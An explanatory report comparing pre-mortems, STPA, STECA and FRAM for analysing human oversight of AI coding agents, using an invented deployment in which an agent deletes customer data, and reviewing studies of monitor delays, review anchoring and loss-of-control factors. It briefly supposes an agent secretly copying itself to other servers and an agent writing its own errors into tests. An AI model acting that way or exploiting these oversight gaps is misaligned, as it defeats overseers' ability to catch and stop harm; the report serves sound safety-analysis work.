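The largest field record comes from Savannah River, where EFCOG reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years. Participants listed 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, and each session took about three hours. The shortest list had 11 risks and the longest had 60.

After a pre-mortem, project teams at the site usually used guide lists to check each project activity for risks they had missed. Of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems. EFCOG concludes that pre-mortems find the vast majority of risks and are far more efficient than other methods.

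The percentages overstate the pre-mortem's advantage because it came first and got the credit for every risk that both methods would have found. If the teams had started with the activity-by-activity review, the percentages might have been quite different. The later reviews added 112 risks, and EFCOG found that about the same proportion of them were serious as among the pre-mortem risks (19%). This implies that the pre-mortems missed roughly 20 serious risks, although some of them may have been impossible to see so early in a project.

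The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many risks the teams kept after reviewing them. EFCOG examined the registers of 19 projects, and the average project pre-mortem produced 34 risks. If the 313 risks came from those 19 projects, the teams kept 48% of about 646. Some of the others were probably duplicates that the teams merged. A risk's inclusion in the register shows only that a team took it seriously. EFCOG does not compare the lists with what later went wrong, so the review can't establish recall or precision.

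A much smaller case is more relevant to human supervision. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022), Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe two pre-mortems on a service that would lend tablets to people with little computer experience and connect them by video to human tutors. Six team members held one pre-mortem on using the device and another on borrowing and returning it, and finished both in an hour and a half. The first produced 17 reasons for failure and the second 13. Of the 33 solutions they proposed, 15 were new to everyone on the team. Bettin and colleagues don't report how many of the reasons for failure were new to everyone, which would have been more useful here.

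The team's most interesting discovery was that its design depended on enthusiastic librarians to hand out the tablets. While discussing an imagined failure in which a librarian made the device sound difficult or did not follow the procedure, the team realised that it had only ever worked with librarians who were enthusiastic about the project. Planners of AI oversight can easily make the same mistake. A review process may work well in a trial because the reviewers are volunteers who care about it, but badly a year later with people who have 200 requests to get through.

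Miller, who led an outside team that reviewed strategies and concepts for the US Defense Department from 2002 to 2007, writes that in a couple of dozen reviews, a pre-mortem always taught the team and its sponsors something new. This is only the opinion of a user who advocates the method, but it addresses whether the findings were new, which a simple count of risks doesn't measure.

### A pre-mortem of the coding-agent deployment

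Suppose the company with the coding agent holds a pre-mortem a month before launch. Six people attend: the project manager, the two reviewers, the on-call engineer, a member of the policy team and a database administrator from another department. The leader tells them that it is six months after launch, the agent has permanently deleted the records of 9,000 customers, nobody stopped it in time, and the company has withdrawn it. They silently write down reasons for the failure for ten minutes, then read them out in turn.

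A good session might produce the following list.

| Reason for the failure | Likely to come up? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reviewers had too many requests and approved the deletion without reading it | Comes easily | Everyone knows the workload |
| 2. The engineer ignored an alert because most earlier alerts had been false | Comes easily | Everyone has heard of such accidents |
| 3. The monitoring report arrived 30 minutes after the deletion | Comes easily | The delay is in the plan |
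| 4. One reviewer was ill and nobody covered that half of the queue | Comes easily | It happens in every team |
| 5. A reviewer had doubts but approved because a release was due | Easily missed | A reviewer has to say so in front of the manager |
| 6. The engineer waited for permission, because a halt would stop work for every customer | Easily missed | Managers assume the engineer already has permission |
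| 7. The halt stopped the agent but not the commands it had already queued | Easily missed | Few people know how the queue works |
| 8. The policy team exempted two commands in different months, and together they deleted the data | Easily missed | Each exemption looked harmless |
| 9. The deletion needed two requests, and each reviewer saw only one of them | Easily missed | Each reviewer thinks about a single queue |
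| 10. Approvals rose, so the manager decided that the agent had improved and moved one reviewer to other work | Easily missed | It would have looked like good management |

The division into easy and hard reasons is a guess about what a typical team would think of. But most of the hard reasons concern authority, rules and management, the causes that Suokas and Pyy judged four older methods least likely to catch.

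The four easy reasons are real, and the third is serious enough to delay the launch, but the company could have written them all down without a meeting. The pre-mortem is worth holding for the other six, and finding those depends on who attends. The database administrator knows about the queued commands, and the engineer knows how it feels to consider halting everything at three in the morning. If either is absent, the team will probably miss the reason that person would have given.

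Ranking can then eliminate reasons that came out in the silent writing. Six people with three votes each have 18 votes. If overload gets six, the ignored alert five and the late report four, only three votes remain for everything else. The queued commands might get one, from the administrator who thought of them. Votes measure how many people already share a worry, so a sensible manager would also investigate every reason that only one person wrote down and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. The manager could check the queued commands with one test of the halt button.

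Some remedies take little effort. The manager can deal with the sixth reason in an afternoon by putting in writing that the engineer may halt the agent without asking anyone. The eighth requires someone to examine all the exemptions together, perhaps once a month. Overload, the first reason that came to mind, is the hardest to fix because the company would have to hire more reviewers or send them fewer requests.

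### Objections and replies

A pre-mortem can find little that its participants don't know. None of the ten reasons above involves the agent's supplier, because nobody in the room deals with the supplier. The clinic workshops that Potts and colleagues studied had a similar gap at the boundary with other health services. Defenders reply that this is easy to improve. Savannah River invites "wild card" members, experienced outsiders who tend to challenge the project's assumptions. Dickinson cites a 2014 study by Faily, Parkin and Lyle in which people without a technical background contributed readily to a pre-mortem on cybersecurity. Both examples support inviting a wider group, but whoever chooses the participants still has to guess who has the missing knowledge.

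The method also includes no way of knowing when the list is complete. EFCOG recommends ending the silent writing when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing at the same time. That is a practical way to tell when people have run out of ideas, but many hazards may still be missing from the list. The usual defence is that a pre-mortem is only a first pass. EFCOG says it will never capture every risk, and Bettin and colleagues recommend it for dangerous systems only as a complement to more deliberate methods. Holding one session for each part of the service, as they chose to do, is an easy improvement. The coding-agent team could do the same for approval, monitoring, halting and rule changes, which would make it harder to forget the policy team.

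A third worry is that asking people to imagine a disaster may lead them to compete to tell the most dramatic story, such as an agent that secretly copies itself to another company's servers, while a badly written exemption gets no attention. The worry has some merit, but Gallop's experiment partly answers it, because the panel scored plausibility as well as creativity and the pre-mortem teams still did better. An unlikely story can also be useful if the harm would be severe. But a team should not assume that a failure is likely because it is easy to explain. The leader declared the failure certain to get people thinking, not because there was evidence that it would happen.

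Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn of other side effects when governments use pre-mortems. News of a pre-mortem may leak and undermine support for a strategy, and participants may use the exercise to water down a plan or drag it out in a futile attempt to remove all risk. Their answer was to hold pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. People may well speak more freely that way, but without a dated list, nobody can later check which predictions came true, and a new manager can't find out what the old team feared. An AI company could keep a list of the predicted reasons for failure without naming who gave them.

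A company should worry most that people will find a hazard and carry on anyway. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year-long project. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complex, yet surprisingly few teams cut their designs back. Klein would reply that a pre-mortem also makes people quicker to notice early signs of trouble, so it can help even when the plan stays the same. That may be true of a game that is running late, but it is less reassuring when the harm is a deletion that takes a second, which leaves little time to notice early signs and act on them.

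The time a pre-mortem takes is the weakest objection to it. The session on the coding agent would take six people about two hours, or 12 hours of work, which is as long as the reviewers need for 300 requests. The company could repeat a session that short. Dickinson proposes a "midmortem" halfway through a project, partly because earlier research found that teams are more open to changing course at that point. The only evidence for it is feedback from 14 business students, but the idea suits oversight because oversight can erode after launch, and six months in the reviewers would know which prompts they had stopped reading.

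### Adding an AI model to the session

Language models can produce reasons for failure in seconds, so they might be able to replace or improve the pre-mortem meeting. In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) compared students' pre-mortem reasons with those of GPT-4 for the same plan. This was a qualitative case study, so it can't show which list would contain more real hazards.

Two related methods provide better evidence. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) held ten workshops in which 54 people worked out the possible effects of an AI product, with or without help from an AI model. Some teams traced chains of consequences from the product, and others imagined what a particular person affected by it would see, think and feel. Help from AI improved the results for a chatbot companion. The improvement was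 limited for a system that allocates donor kidneys, and the researchers suspect that current models help less with tasks that need deep expertise. Participants also used the AI less when first coming up with ideas than when grouping them and choosing remedies.

Newer models may narrow that gap, but a company should still let people write their lists first. If all six participants read the same model's suggestions beforehand, their lists will resemble one another and may omit an unusual reason that only one of them would have thought of. Govers and colleagues likewise recommend that AI offer only hints during the early stage, and only when a group is stuck.

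A model could be more useful afterwards, for work that is too tedious for people. A year of weekly exemptions gives the policy team 52 exempted commands and 1,326 possible pairs. A model could check every pair for dangerous combinations, which nobody will do by hand. But it would not detect that the engineer is afraid to use the halt command unless the engineer had told somebody.

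## How does STPA look for unsafe actions by human supervisors?

STPA depends less than a pre-mortem on what participants happen to think of, because analysts ask the same four questions about every decision in their diagram. They can still answer badly, but they have to ask about the policy team if it is in the diagram.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, whether or not anything has broken. In older methods of hazard analysis, analysts divide a system into parts, work out how each part could fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that this suits simple machinery but misses accidents in which every part does what its designers specified.

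One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. But the legs also set off the sensors when they unfolded, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs, sensors and software all worked as specified. The fault was in the specification, which didn't mention the false signal.

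Pilots using a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking its brake pedals, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so the pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. The best remedy was to change the simulator's software, rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals. A company that retrains its reviewers for approving too much could be making a mistake similar to blaming the pilots, if its screens never show reviewers what happened after they clicked "approve".

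In the invented deployment, too, customers could lose their data without any part failing. The agent runs a command that a reviewer has approved, the monitoring report arrives after 30 minutes as planned, the engineer follows the procedure, and the halt command works, but by then the data is gone.

### Losses and hazards

STPA has four steps. Analysts begin by agreeing on the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders would find unacceptable. For the coding agent, two losses are enough: customers permanently lose data (L-1), or they can't use the service for hours (L-2).

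They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. A hazard has to be something the designers can prevent. At a nuclear power station, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, while a wind blowing towards the nearest city is not. "The reviewer is tired" is not a hazard either. It is one possible cause of a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. They recommend a list of no more than seven to ten hazards. Three will do here:

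- H-1: The agent makes a destructive change that nobody has effectively checked.
- H-2: The agent does damage faster than supervisors can notice and stop it.
- H-3: The agent leaves live systems broken or half-changed.

Reversing a hazard gives a safety requirement. For H-2, supervisors must be able to notice and stop damage before it becomes permanent. Carlucci and colleagues, who list a very similar hazard, add a requirement in case prevention fails. The system must detect when an agent is working faster than its supervisors can follow, and slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up. The invented company has no such mechanism, so the analysis has found a gap before anyone has drawn a diagram.

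### Who controls what

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure. The policy team goes at the top, with the reviewers and the on-call engineer below it, then the agent, then the live systems. Downward arrows represent control actions, and upward arrows represent feedback. The part that concerns supervisors can also be shown in a table.

| Supervisor | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
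| Policy team | Exempt a command from approval | None |
| Reviewers | Approve a change; reject a change | The agent's requests |
| On-call engineer | Halt the agent; restart the agent | A monitoring report after 30 minutes |

Leveson and Thomas point out that the drawing alone can make flaws obvious, for example when someone has to make a decision without the information they need. The policy team is in this situation, because it could exempt a command in March and never learn that the agent used it to delete something in June.

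The diagram shows the two reviewers side by side with no line between them. The handbook warns that people in this arrangement may each assume the other has dealt with a problem. In the pre-mortem, somebody had to think of a deletion split across two requests, with each reviewer seeing only one. In STPA, the missing line gives analysts a reason to ask about such a case.

The arrows show what the designers intend. An arrow from the engineer to the agent means that a halt command exists, but the command may arrive too late or not do what the engineer expects.

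### Four questions about each decision

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. Analysts take each control action and ask whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways:

1. The supervisor does not provide it.
2. The supervisor provides it when it is unsafe.
3. The supervisor provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The supervisor stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

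The table above contains five control actions, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 prompts.

Each entry must include a controller, a type, a control action and a context. An entry might read "the reviewer (controller) gives (type) approval for a change (action) when the change deletes records that have no backup (context)". Analysts also note which hazard the action could cause, in this case H-1. The context is essential because approving changes is the reviewer's job and is usually safe.

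The context must be a fact about the system, not the supervisor's belief about it. "The reviewer approves a change that she wrongly thinks is routine" would be a bad entry because it combines the unsafe action with one explanation for it. She might instead have approved the change because a release was due, and analysts who have already written down a mistaken belief may not look for other explanations.

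Here are the entries for two of the five control actions.

| Prompt | Reviewer: approve change | Engineer: halt agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not approve a repair while a fault is keeping customers offline (H-3) | Does not halt the agent while it is deleting customer data (H-2) |
| Provided wrongly | Approves a change that deletes records with no backup (H-1) | Halts the agent while it is halfway through moving records between databases (H-3) |
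| Wrong time or order | Approves a deletion before the backup has finished (H-1) | Halts the agent after the deletion has become permanent (H-2) |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable: an approval is a single decision | Not applicable: a halt is a single command, and "restart agent" covers a halt that ends too soon |

Each of the 20 prompts can produce several unsafe control actions or none. The question about duration applies only to actions that last. Approving, rejecting, halting and restarting are momentary, so dropping the question for those four leaves 16 prompts. An exemption from approval, however, can last for years. The policy team might exempt a model that uses the command carefully and leave the exemption in force after the supplier has replaced the model.

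The table includes harm from too much intervention as well as too little. None of the ten reasons in the pre-mortem involved a halt that did damage, probably because the leader had told everyone to imagine a deletion that nobody stopped. One remedy from that session, letting the engineer halt the agent without asking anyone, is still a good idea. But judging by the table, the engineer also needs either a way to see whether the agent is partway through a change or a halt command that first completes or undoes the current step.

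Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete. This holds for any control action on the list, but it doesn't help with actions that analysts have left off. For example, the control structure above has no manager, so none of the 20 prompts would reveal the hazard from the pre-mortem, in which a manager reassigns a reviewer because approvals have risen. If the analysts add a manager who assigns reviewers, they get four more prompts. One of them leads almost directly to this hazard, because the manager removes a reviewer while the number of dangerous requests stays the same.

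### Tracing one late halt

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about. These explanations are called loss scenarios. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts them into four classes according to where in the control loop the problem lies. Applied to a late halt, they are:

- Decision: the engineer has accurate information but still acts late.
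- Feedback: the information is late, missing or wrong.
- Control path: the engineer gives the command in time, but it does not reach the agent in time.
- Process: the command reaches the agent in time, but the damage continues.

Suppose the agent starts deleting customer records at two in the morning, and the loss becomes permanent after 20 minutes. The monitoring report takes 30 minutes to arrive, and the engineer takes five to read it. The agent deleted test data the night before, so the engineer assumes it is doing the same again and takes another ten minutes to notice the customers' names. This mistaken belief about the system's current state is a wrong process model. The engineer takes five minutes to decide on a halt, then spends 15 trying to reach a manager because nobody has said who may stop work for every customer, and one more carrying out the halt.

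time to halt = 30 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 15 + 1 = 66 minutes

Three of these delays come from the slow feedback, the wrong process model and the unclear authority, all of which the company could fix. The calculation shows what the company would gain from fixing them, assuming that reports could arrive immediately.

| What the company fixes | Minutes until the halt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 |
| Beliefs and authority | 41 |
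| Feedback | 36 |
| Feedback and beliefs | 26 |
| Feedback and authority | 21 |
| All three | 11 |

Only the last row comes in under the 20-minute limit. The pre-mortem listed the late report and the wait for permission as separate reasons for failure, so a manager could easily have fixed one and considered the problem solved. The times are invented, but an analyst who follows one control action around the whole loop has to add up the delays.

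Thomas advises analysts to look for a remedy while the scenario is still general, and to work out the details only if they can't find one. The company could, for instance, hold every irreversible command for 90 minutes before it takes effect. This would leave enough time for the halt even with all three problems, but it would slow some legitimate work.

The other two classes lead to different remedies. The engineer may halt the wrong agent if several are running with similar labels, or halt the right one after other automated systems have already picked up its harmful change. A similar problem, commands still waiting in a queue, came up in the pre-mortem only because a database administrator happened to attend. STPA requires the analyst to ask about such problems, but Thomas notes that the answers may have to come from experts in the system, so somebody still has to find people like the administrator.

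Thomas also reports that sorting scenarios this way makes the results depend less on the analyst, though the approach takes longer to teach. He developed it himself, so independent teams would need to confirm this.

### An AI company's own coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent internally. A safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent are the three controllers in their control structure, with seven control actions in total. Analysts using STPA check four ways each action could be unsafe, which gave 28 cases to consider. They recorded 22 unsafe control actions, none of which involved an action stopping too soon or lasting too long.

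The unsafe action the paper discusses at most length is a late halt, in which the safety team stops the agent after it has produced harmful output. The paper traces late halts to several general causes. The team may recognise the danger but have to follow a slow procedure. The warning may be delayed, or may arrive among so many routine messages that nobody notices it. Other automated systems may also have already used the harmful output.

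The full analysis produced about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers condensed into 35 general types. Together, the types cover all six kinds of oversight failure, as these examples show.

| Kind of failure | A matching type of loss scenario |
|---|---|
| Missing signal | The information exists, but the supervisor's usual screen does not show it |
| Misjudged signal | The supervisor trusts the agent because of its past performance and stops checking |
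| Pressure | The supervisor knows the safe action but would pay a price for taking it |
| Missing means or authority | The command has to go through another person, who may not pass it on |
| Late response | The supervisor sees the need to act, but the organisation's procedure takes too long |
| Erosion | Repeated false alarms make the supervisor slower to react to a real one |

One less familiar type of unsafe action is halting the agent when nothing is wrong, which supervisors may do if they overreact after an accident. Each unnecessary halt makes colleagues less willing to respect the next one, so overusing the halt command could weaken it. This is another reason to count unnecessary halts as unsafe.

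This breadth suggests that STPA can accommodate any kind of oversight failure, including the human and managerial causes that older methods often missed. It is weaker evidence that analysts would find the right failures in a particular company. A language model proposed the 250 scenarios, and a separate instance grouped them. The researchers checked the results by hand, but they warn that a model's suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider, and they call the list a set of candidates. An expert on automation could also have named many of the types from memory. STPA also links each one to a particular person and command, so the company knows where to look.

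This analysis uses only public documents. The researchers had no operating data, so they couldn't check whether any of the scenarios occur in practice and declined to rank them by likelihood or severity. A developer could use its own incident history to check the scenarios and rank them.

### Controls that nobody owns

STPA starts from a control structure, so it is hard to apply when the documents don't make clear who controls what. Carlucci and colleagues therefore also used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for checking a written plan for missing controls. Analysts check that each control has somebody to operate it and feedback to guide that person. They also check that somebody is responsible for each safety task, and that people whose decisions affect one another coordinate.

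STECA needs a single description of how a system will operate. AI developers don't publish one, so the researchers wrote their own by combining safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. Where the sources didn't address a question of governance, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. They planned a second pass to compare the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as operational research and whistleblowers' accounts, and to mark each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

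The first pass produced about 50 findings. The sources describe everyday monitoring and code review in some detail, and most of the findings there concern capacity, such as whether a 30-minute delay is short enough for a fast agent. The sources contain much less about who is in charge. Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the rules on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use
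- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, so it is surprising that the public record doesn't show who is responsible for reporting. The companies may have assigned the job internally.

In the researchers' own table, a senior safety officer can restrict the scope of deployment as part of general decisions about scaling, so the asymmetry between expanding and contracting a deployment is less stark than it sounds. The narrower but still important power to pull back a model already in use when people lose confidence in it has no named owner. The invented engineer needs that power in the middle of the night.

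Another gap concerns the people who write the rules. For example, the documents describe mechanisms that enforce a list of permitted commands, but not who keeps the list up to date. The invented company is better off because it has a policy team, but that team receives no feedback, so it can't tell whether the rules still work.

### How ordinary variation adds up

Oversight can also decay when every control has an owner and works as designed. To study this, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts divide the work into activities and describe what each one needs, such as inputs, resources, time and rules. They then trace how each activity's output affects the others, and ask what would happen if several activities were at the poor end of their normal range at once.

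A simple calculation shows why this matters, although FRAM itself does not require one. Suppose a dangerous command has to get past three independent checks, and each misses one in ten. Then one command in a thousand gets past all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If each of the three checks goes from missing one dangerous command in ten to missing two in ten, the share that gets past all three rises eightfold, from one in a thousand to eight in a thousand (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). The owner of each check might not notice that its miss rate has doubled.

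The researchers modelled six activities: developing software with the agent, generating the code, integrating it into the company's codebase, monitoring the agent, providing the infrastructure and setting the rules. In the model, the rules affect development, code generation, integration and monitoring, so one bad change to them can weaken all four. Monitoring takes place after the agent has finished a session, so a reviewer may accept the code before a warning arrives.

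From this model they derived four patterns by which oversight could erode.

**Correlated drift** would weaken all three checks in the calculation together. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, somebody removes alerts that have never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Each of these is reasonable on its own, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and fatigue from false alarms, so they all reduce the safety margin.

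When a company changes models, the new model can behave differently from the first day, while the monitoring is still set up for the old one. The monitoring suddenly becomes less effective, and a company that watches only for gradual change may miss it.

The agent adds code, tests and documentation to the codebase, then uses them to guide its next task. Over months, more and more of the material that reviewers treat as normal comes from the agent. If the agent consistently makes the same mistake, it may eventually write that mistake into its tests as correct behavior.

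**The agent's explanation can anchor the review.** The reviewer receives the code together with the agent's account of what the code does and why, and tends to check whether the code matches that account instead of judging it independently. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

The fourth pattern applies especially to the invented reviewers. Hiring a third reviewer would reduce the workload, but all three would still read the agent's explanation first. The company could instead show a reviewer the command alone, ask what it will do, and then reveal the explanation. This would take longer, so it might make sense only for destructive commands.

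Drift is the best supported of the four patterns, because it fits Anthropic's report that its users were adding broad exemptions month by month. For the other three, the researchers offer a plausible mechanism but no measurements. FRAM is a method for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only documents about how people are supposed to work. They also had to set aside FRAM's assumption that technology behaves consistently, because an AI agent's output varies about as much as a person's. The four patterns are somewhat more credible because the researchers dropped two others, one that existing controls made unrealistic and one that was ordinary software quality management.

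FRAM leads to different remedies from STPA. A company can meet many of STPA's requirements once, for example by naming the person who may halt the agent, but it has to keep measuring to detect erosion. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of exceptions, the quality of sampled reviews, and the volume of code per reviewer. They recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, so that each analysis can build on the one before, but this order is untested because they ran all three in parallel.

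### Other AI systems

For *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) had better access. They applied STPA to three AI systems, mostly by working with people who were developing or using them. One system warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies, another adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third generates images for storyboards. For the insulin system, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

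The sepsis system is the most instructive example for human oversight. Formally, it advises and the doctor decides. But if a hospital requires doctors to use the warnings, the system constrains their decisions, so Rismani and colleagues drew it as a controller of the doctor. The same could happen to the coding-agent reviewers if the company added an automatic risk score and made them justify any decision that departed from it. They would still click "approve" or "reject", but the score would largely determine their choice.

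Rismani and colleagues found three other problems that also apply to the coding agent. Feedback was often missing between teams, for instance when developers trained a model on data that another group had collected for its own purposes. Users misunderstood what a system could do or why it had raised an alarm. A doctor who misunderstands a sepsis alarm, for example, may order the wrong test. Retraining, updates and new uses could also change a system faster than its safeguards changed. They see this as the main difference from traditional uses of STPA, which usually involve machines whose abilities stay the same.

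They turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE. It counts losses other than physical harm, such as a breach of a patient's privacy or damage to a doctor's reputation, and lets the same AI system appear as a controller in one diagram and as something being controlled in another. Rismani did most of the analysis and then compared the hazards with published research and experts' views. This comparison is a reasonable check on whether the hazards are plausible, but it doesn't show whether any of them later caused harm.

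In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett and four colleagues compiled a table of general ways in which people could lose control of an AI system, for analysts to use as prompts when they write loss scenarios. Several concern the supervisor's decisions. People may know that they should shut a system down but refuse because their revenue or essential services depend on it, or because they have staked their reputations on it. They may also relax a safeguard after a period without accidents, although the safeguard, or luck, may be the reason there were none.

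Other prompts concern the supervisor's process model. A supervisor who underestimates a system may rely on safeguards meant for a weaker one, while a supervisor who overestimates it may give it work it can't do. An estimate that was accurate at launch can become too low or too high after an update. The invented company's policy team could ask which exemptions depend on a belief about an AI model that has since changed.

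Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chat messages for bomb threats. The unsafe control actions follow the four standard prompts. The human controllers might fail to withdraw an inadequate agent, update it unnecessarily, withdraw it too late, or put it back into service because they wrongly believe it is safe. One cause is that the controllers check a sample of the agent's decisions, miscalculate its error rate and make the wrong correction. Another is that testing and approval take time after the controllers decide on an update, and the agent continues to miss threats in the meantime.

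Barrett and colleagues found the table easy to use, but they had compiled it themselves and knew the example well. They studied only one simple loop, in which people control a system that contains an AI, and left out the managers and regulators above those people. They did not compare their table with any other method, and they say that no method can guarantee a complete list. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, also identified human and organisational causes, such as business pressure that delays a shutdown.

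These studies agree that slow responses, outdated beliefs and missing feedback deserve attention. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they all use the same handbook, which tells analysts to look for late actions, wrong process models and inadequate feedback. One researcher, Fillingham, also worked on both the analysis of the generic AI company and the table of prompts. The details, starting with the control structure, depend on the analysts' judgement. Carlucci and colleagues regard this as normal for such methods, whose purpose is to make the judgements visible so that others can challenge them.

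### Letting a language model fill in the table

STPA is tedious, which makes it tempting to automate. Five control actions give 20 prompts, but 50 would give 200, each with several possible loss scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that divides the work between ordinary software and a language model. The software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot by either describing an unsafe control action or explaining why the slot doesn't apply, so it can't skip prompts as a tired analyst might.

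The number of unsafe control actions still ranged from 45 to 183 per system. Without safeguards, tools that use a language model to fill the slots have also cited safety standards that don't exist and written requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

The tool's developers therefore applied STPA to the tool itself, with its human user as one of the controllers. One hazard was that somebody might email a report before resolving its errors. The tool now blocks PDF and email versions until the engineer resolves the errors or gives a written reason for overriding the block. It never blocks the draft that the engineer needs to correct the errors. The invented company could likewise require a written reason for each exemption and keep it on file.

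The developers also found that differences in wording can make any two hazard lists look less alike than they are. An early version reported that two models disagreed completely because they had given the same controllers different names. For most kinds of entry, a later version that compared words still had a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points lower than one that compared meanings. Overlooking matches could greatly inflate an estimate of how many hazards two teams have missed. In the earlier example of two teams with ten hazards in common, if different wording hides five of them, the estimated total doubles from 30 to 60 (20 × 15 / 5), and the teams will waste time searching for hazards that don't exist.

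The software creates the slots from the control structure, which the language model also writes. If the model leaves out the manager who assigns the reviewers, the software creates no slots for the manager's decisions, and the report will omit them even though every slot is filled.

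## Has STPA found hazards that other methods missed or that later occurred?

Engineers using STPA have found serious flaws in systems that other experts had already approved, and one of these kinds of flaw later shut down both engines of airliners in service. The best-documented successes involve automation that does the wrong thing although nothing has broken, or designers who were wrong about how operators would behave. STPA's success rate is much less clear, because its developers reported many of the successes and few researchers have counted its misses or false alarms.

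Most studies compare STPA with older methods. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes three of them. In fault tree analysis, analysts start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with the smallest parts, ask how each could fail and follow the effects upwards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the method Suokas tested, they examine deviations from the design. For the coding agent, a fault tree might start from the deleted customer data, an FMEA from a part such as the monitoring service, and a HAZOP from a deviation such as requests arriving faster than planned.

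### Engines that shut down when nothing was wrong

Some airliners have software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust on the ground, because the aircraft can leave the runway if one engine keeps pushing while the pilots are trying to stop. The software compares the thrust the pilots have asked for with the thrust the engine is producing, and shuts the engine down if it is producing far too much.

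Rolls-Royce presented an STPA analysis of such a system in 2014. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that engineers had already analysed the system with standard methods, independent reviewers had approved it, and it had been flying for two years. STPA identified 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour, which required several late design changes. It also revealed a potentially catastrophic common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats supposedly independent parts.

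The usual four prompts are enough to expose the danger. vanHoudt and Thomas, in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, apply them to the software's shutdown command, with results that include these:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The software leaves an engine running that is stuck at high thrust while the pilots are abandoning a take-off |
| Provided wrongly | The software shuts down an engine in flight |
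| Wrong time or order | The software shuts down a stuck engine only after the aircraft is going too fast to stop safely |
| Wrong duration | The software withdraws the command before the engine has shut down |

An analyst then asks why the software would shut down an engine in flight. Its process model would have to wrongly show that the aircraft is on the ground and that the engine is stuck. The engine can appear stuck even when no part is broken. If a pilot pulls the thrust levers back quickly, the commanded thrust drops at once, but the engine takes a moment to slow down, and during that moment the readings resemble those from a stuck engine. A second engine is no protection, because the pilot has moved both levers and the same software logic applies to both engines.

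Thomas and Van Houdt report two later incidents in which this kind of software shut down both engines. Regulators had approved the systems without an STPA analysis. The first incident, in 2016, caused only delays. After the second, which Thomas and Van Houdt date to 2018, the aircraft was stuck on the runway and the crew couldn't restart the engines. They write that both shutdowns happened "in exactly the way STPA predicted", with the same missing requirements, gaps in the manuals and unexpected pilot actions. The remedies introduced after the second incident, including new procedures and a software change, also matched those the STPA analysts had proposed years earlier.

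Other sources support much of this account but also qualify it. The 2016 incident is hard to check because, as vanHoudt and Thomas acknowledge, it is obscure. The second incident is probably one that Flying magazine reported from Osaka, where the details match apart from the year. On 17 January 2019, both engines of an All Nippon Airways Boeing 787 with 118 people on board shut down as the pilots tried to use the thrust reversers after landing. The aircraft rolled to a stop on the runway and had to be towed to the gate.

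AVweb's *Engines Quit On Landing 787* cites a Boeing service bulletin suggesting that pilots can trigger the protection software by using the reversers too early. This fits the prediction, since it doesn't require an engine fault. But AVweb cited the bulletin about a week after the landing, so Boeing may have issued it beforehand. If so, the company already knew about the hazard, and STPA's findings were less novel than they appear. Rolls-Royce also made the 787's engines, so it would be useful to know whether the 2014 findings reached the people responsible for that aircraft.

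Thomas and Van Houdt also point to an exemption that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted partly because it had concluded that such systems would respond correctly. They argue that the STPA findings had already contradicted this conclusion. But Boeing's petition, published by the FAA (2016), was about an engine producing too much thrust in a strong crosswind, whereas the incidents involved engines that shut down unnecessarily. The exemption is better evidence that Boeing and the FAA were concentrating on excess thrust than that they had ruled out false shutdowns.

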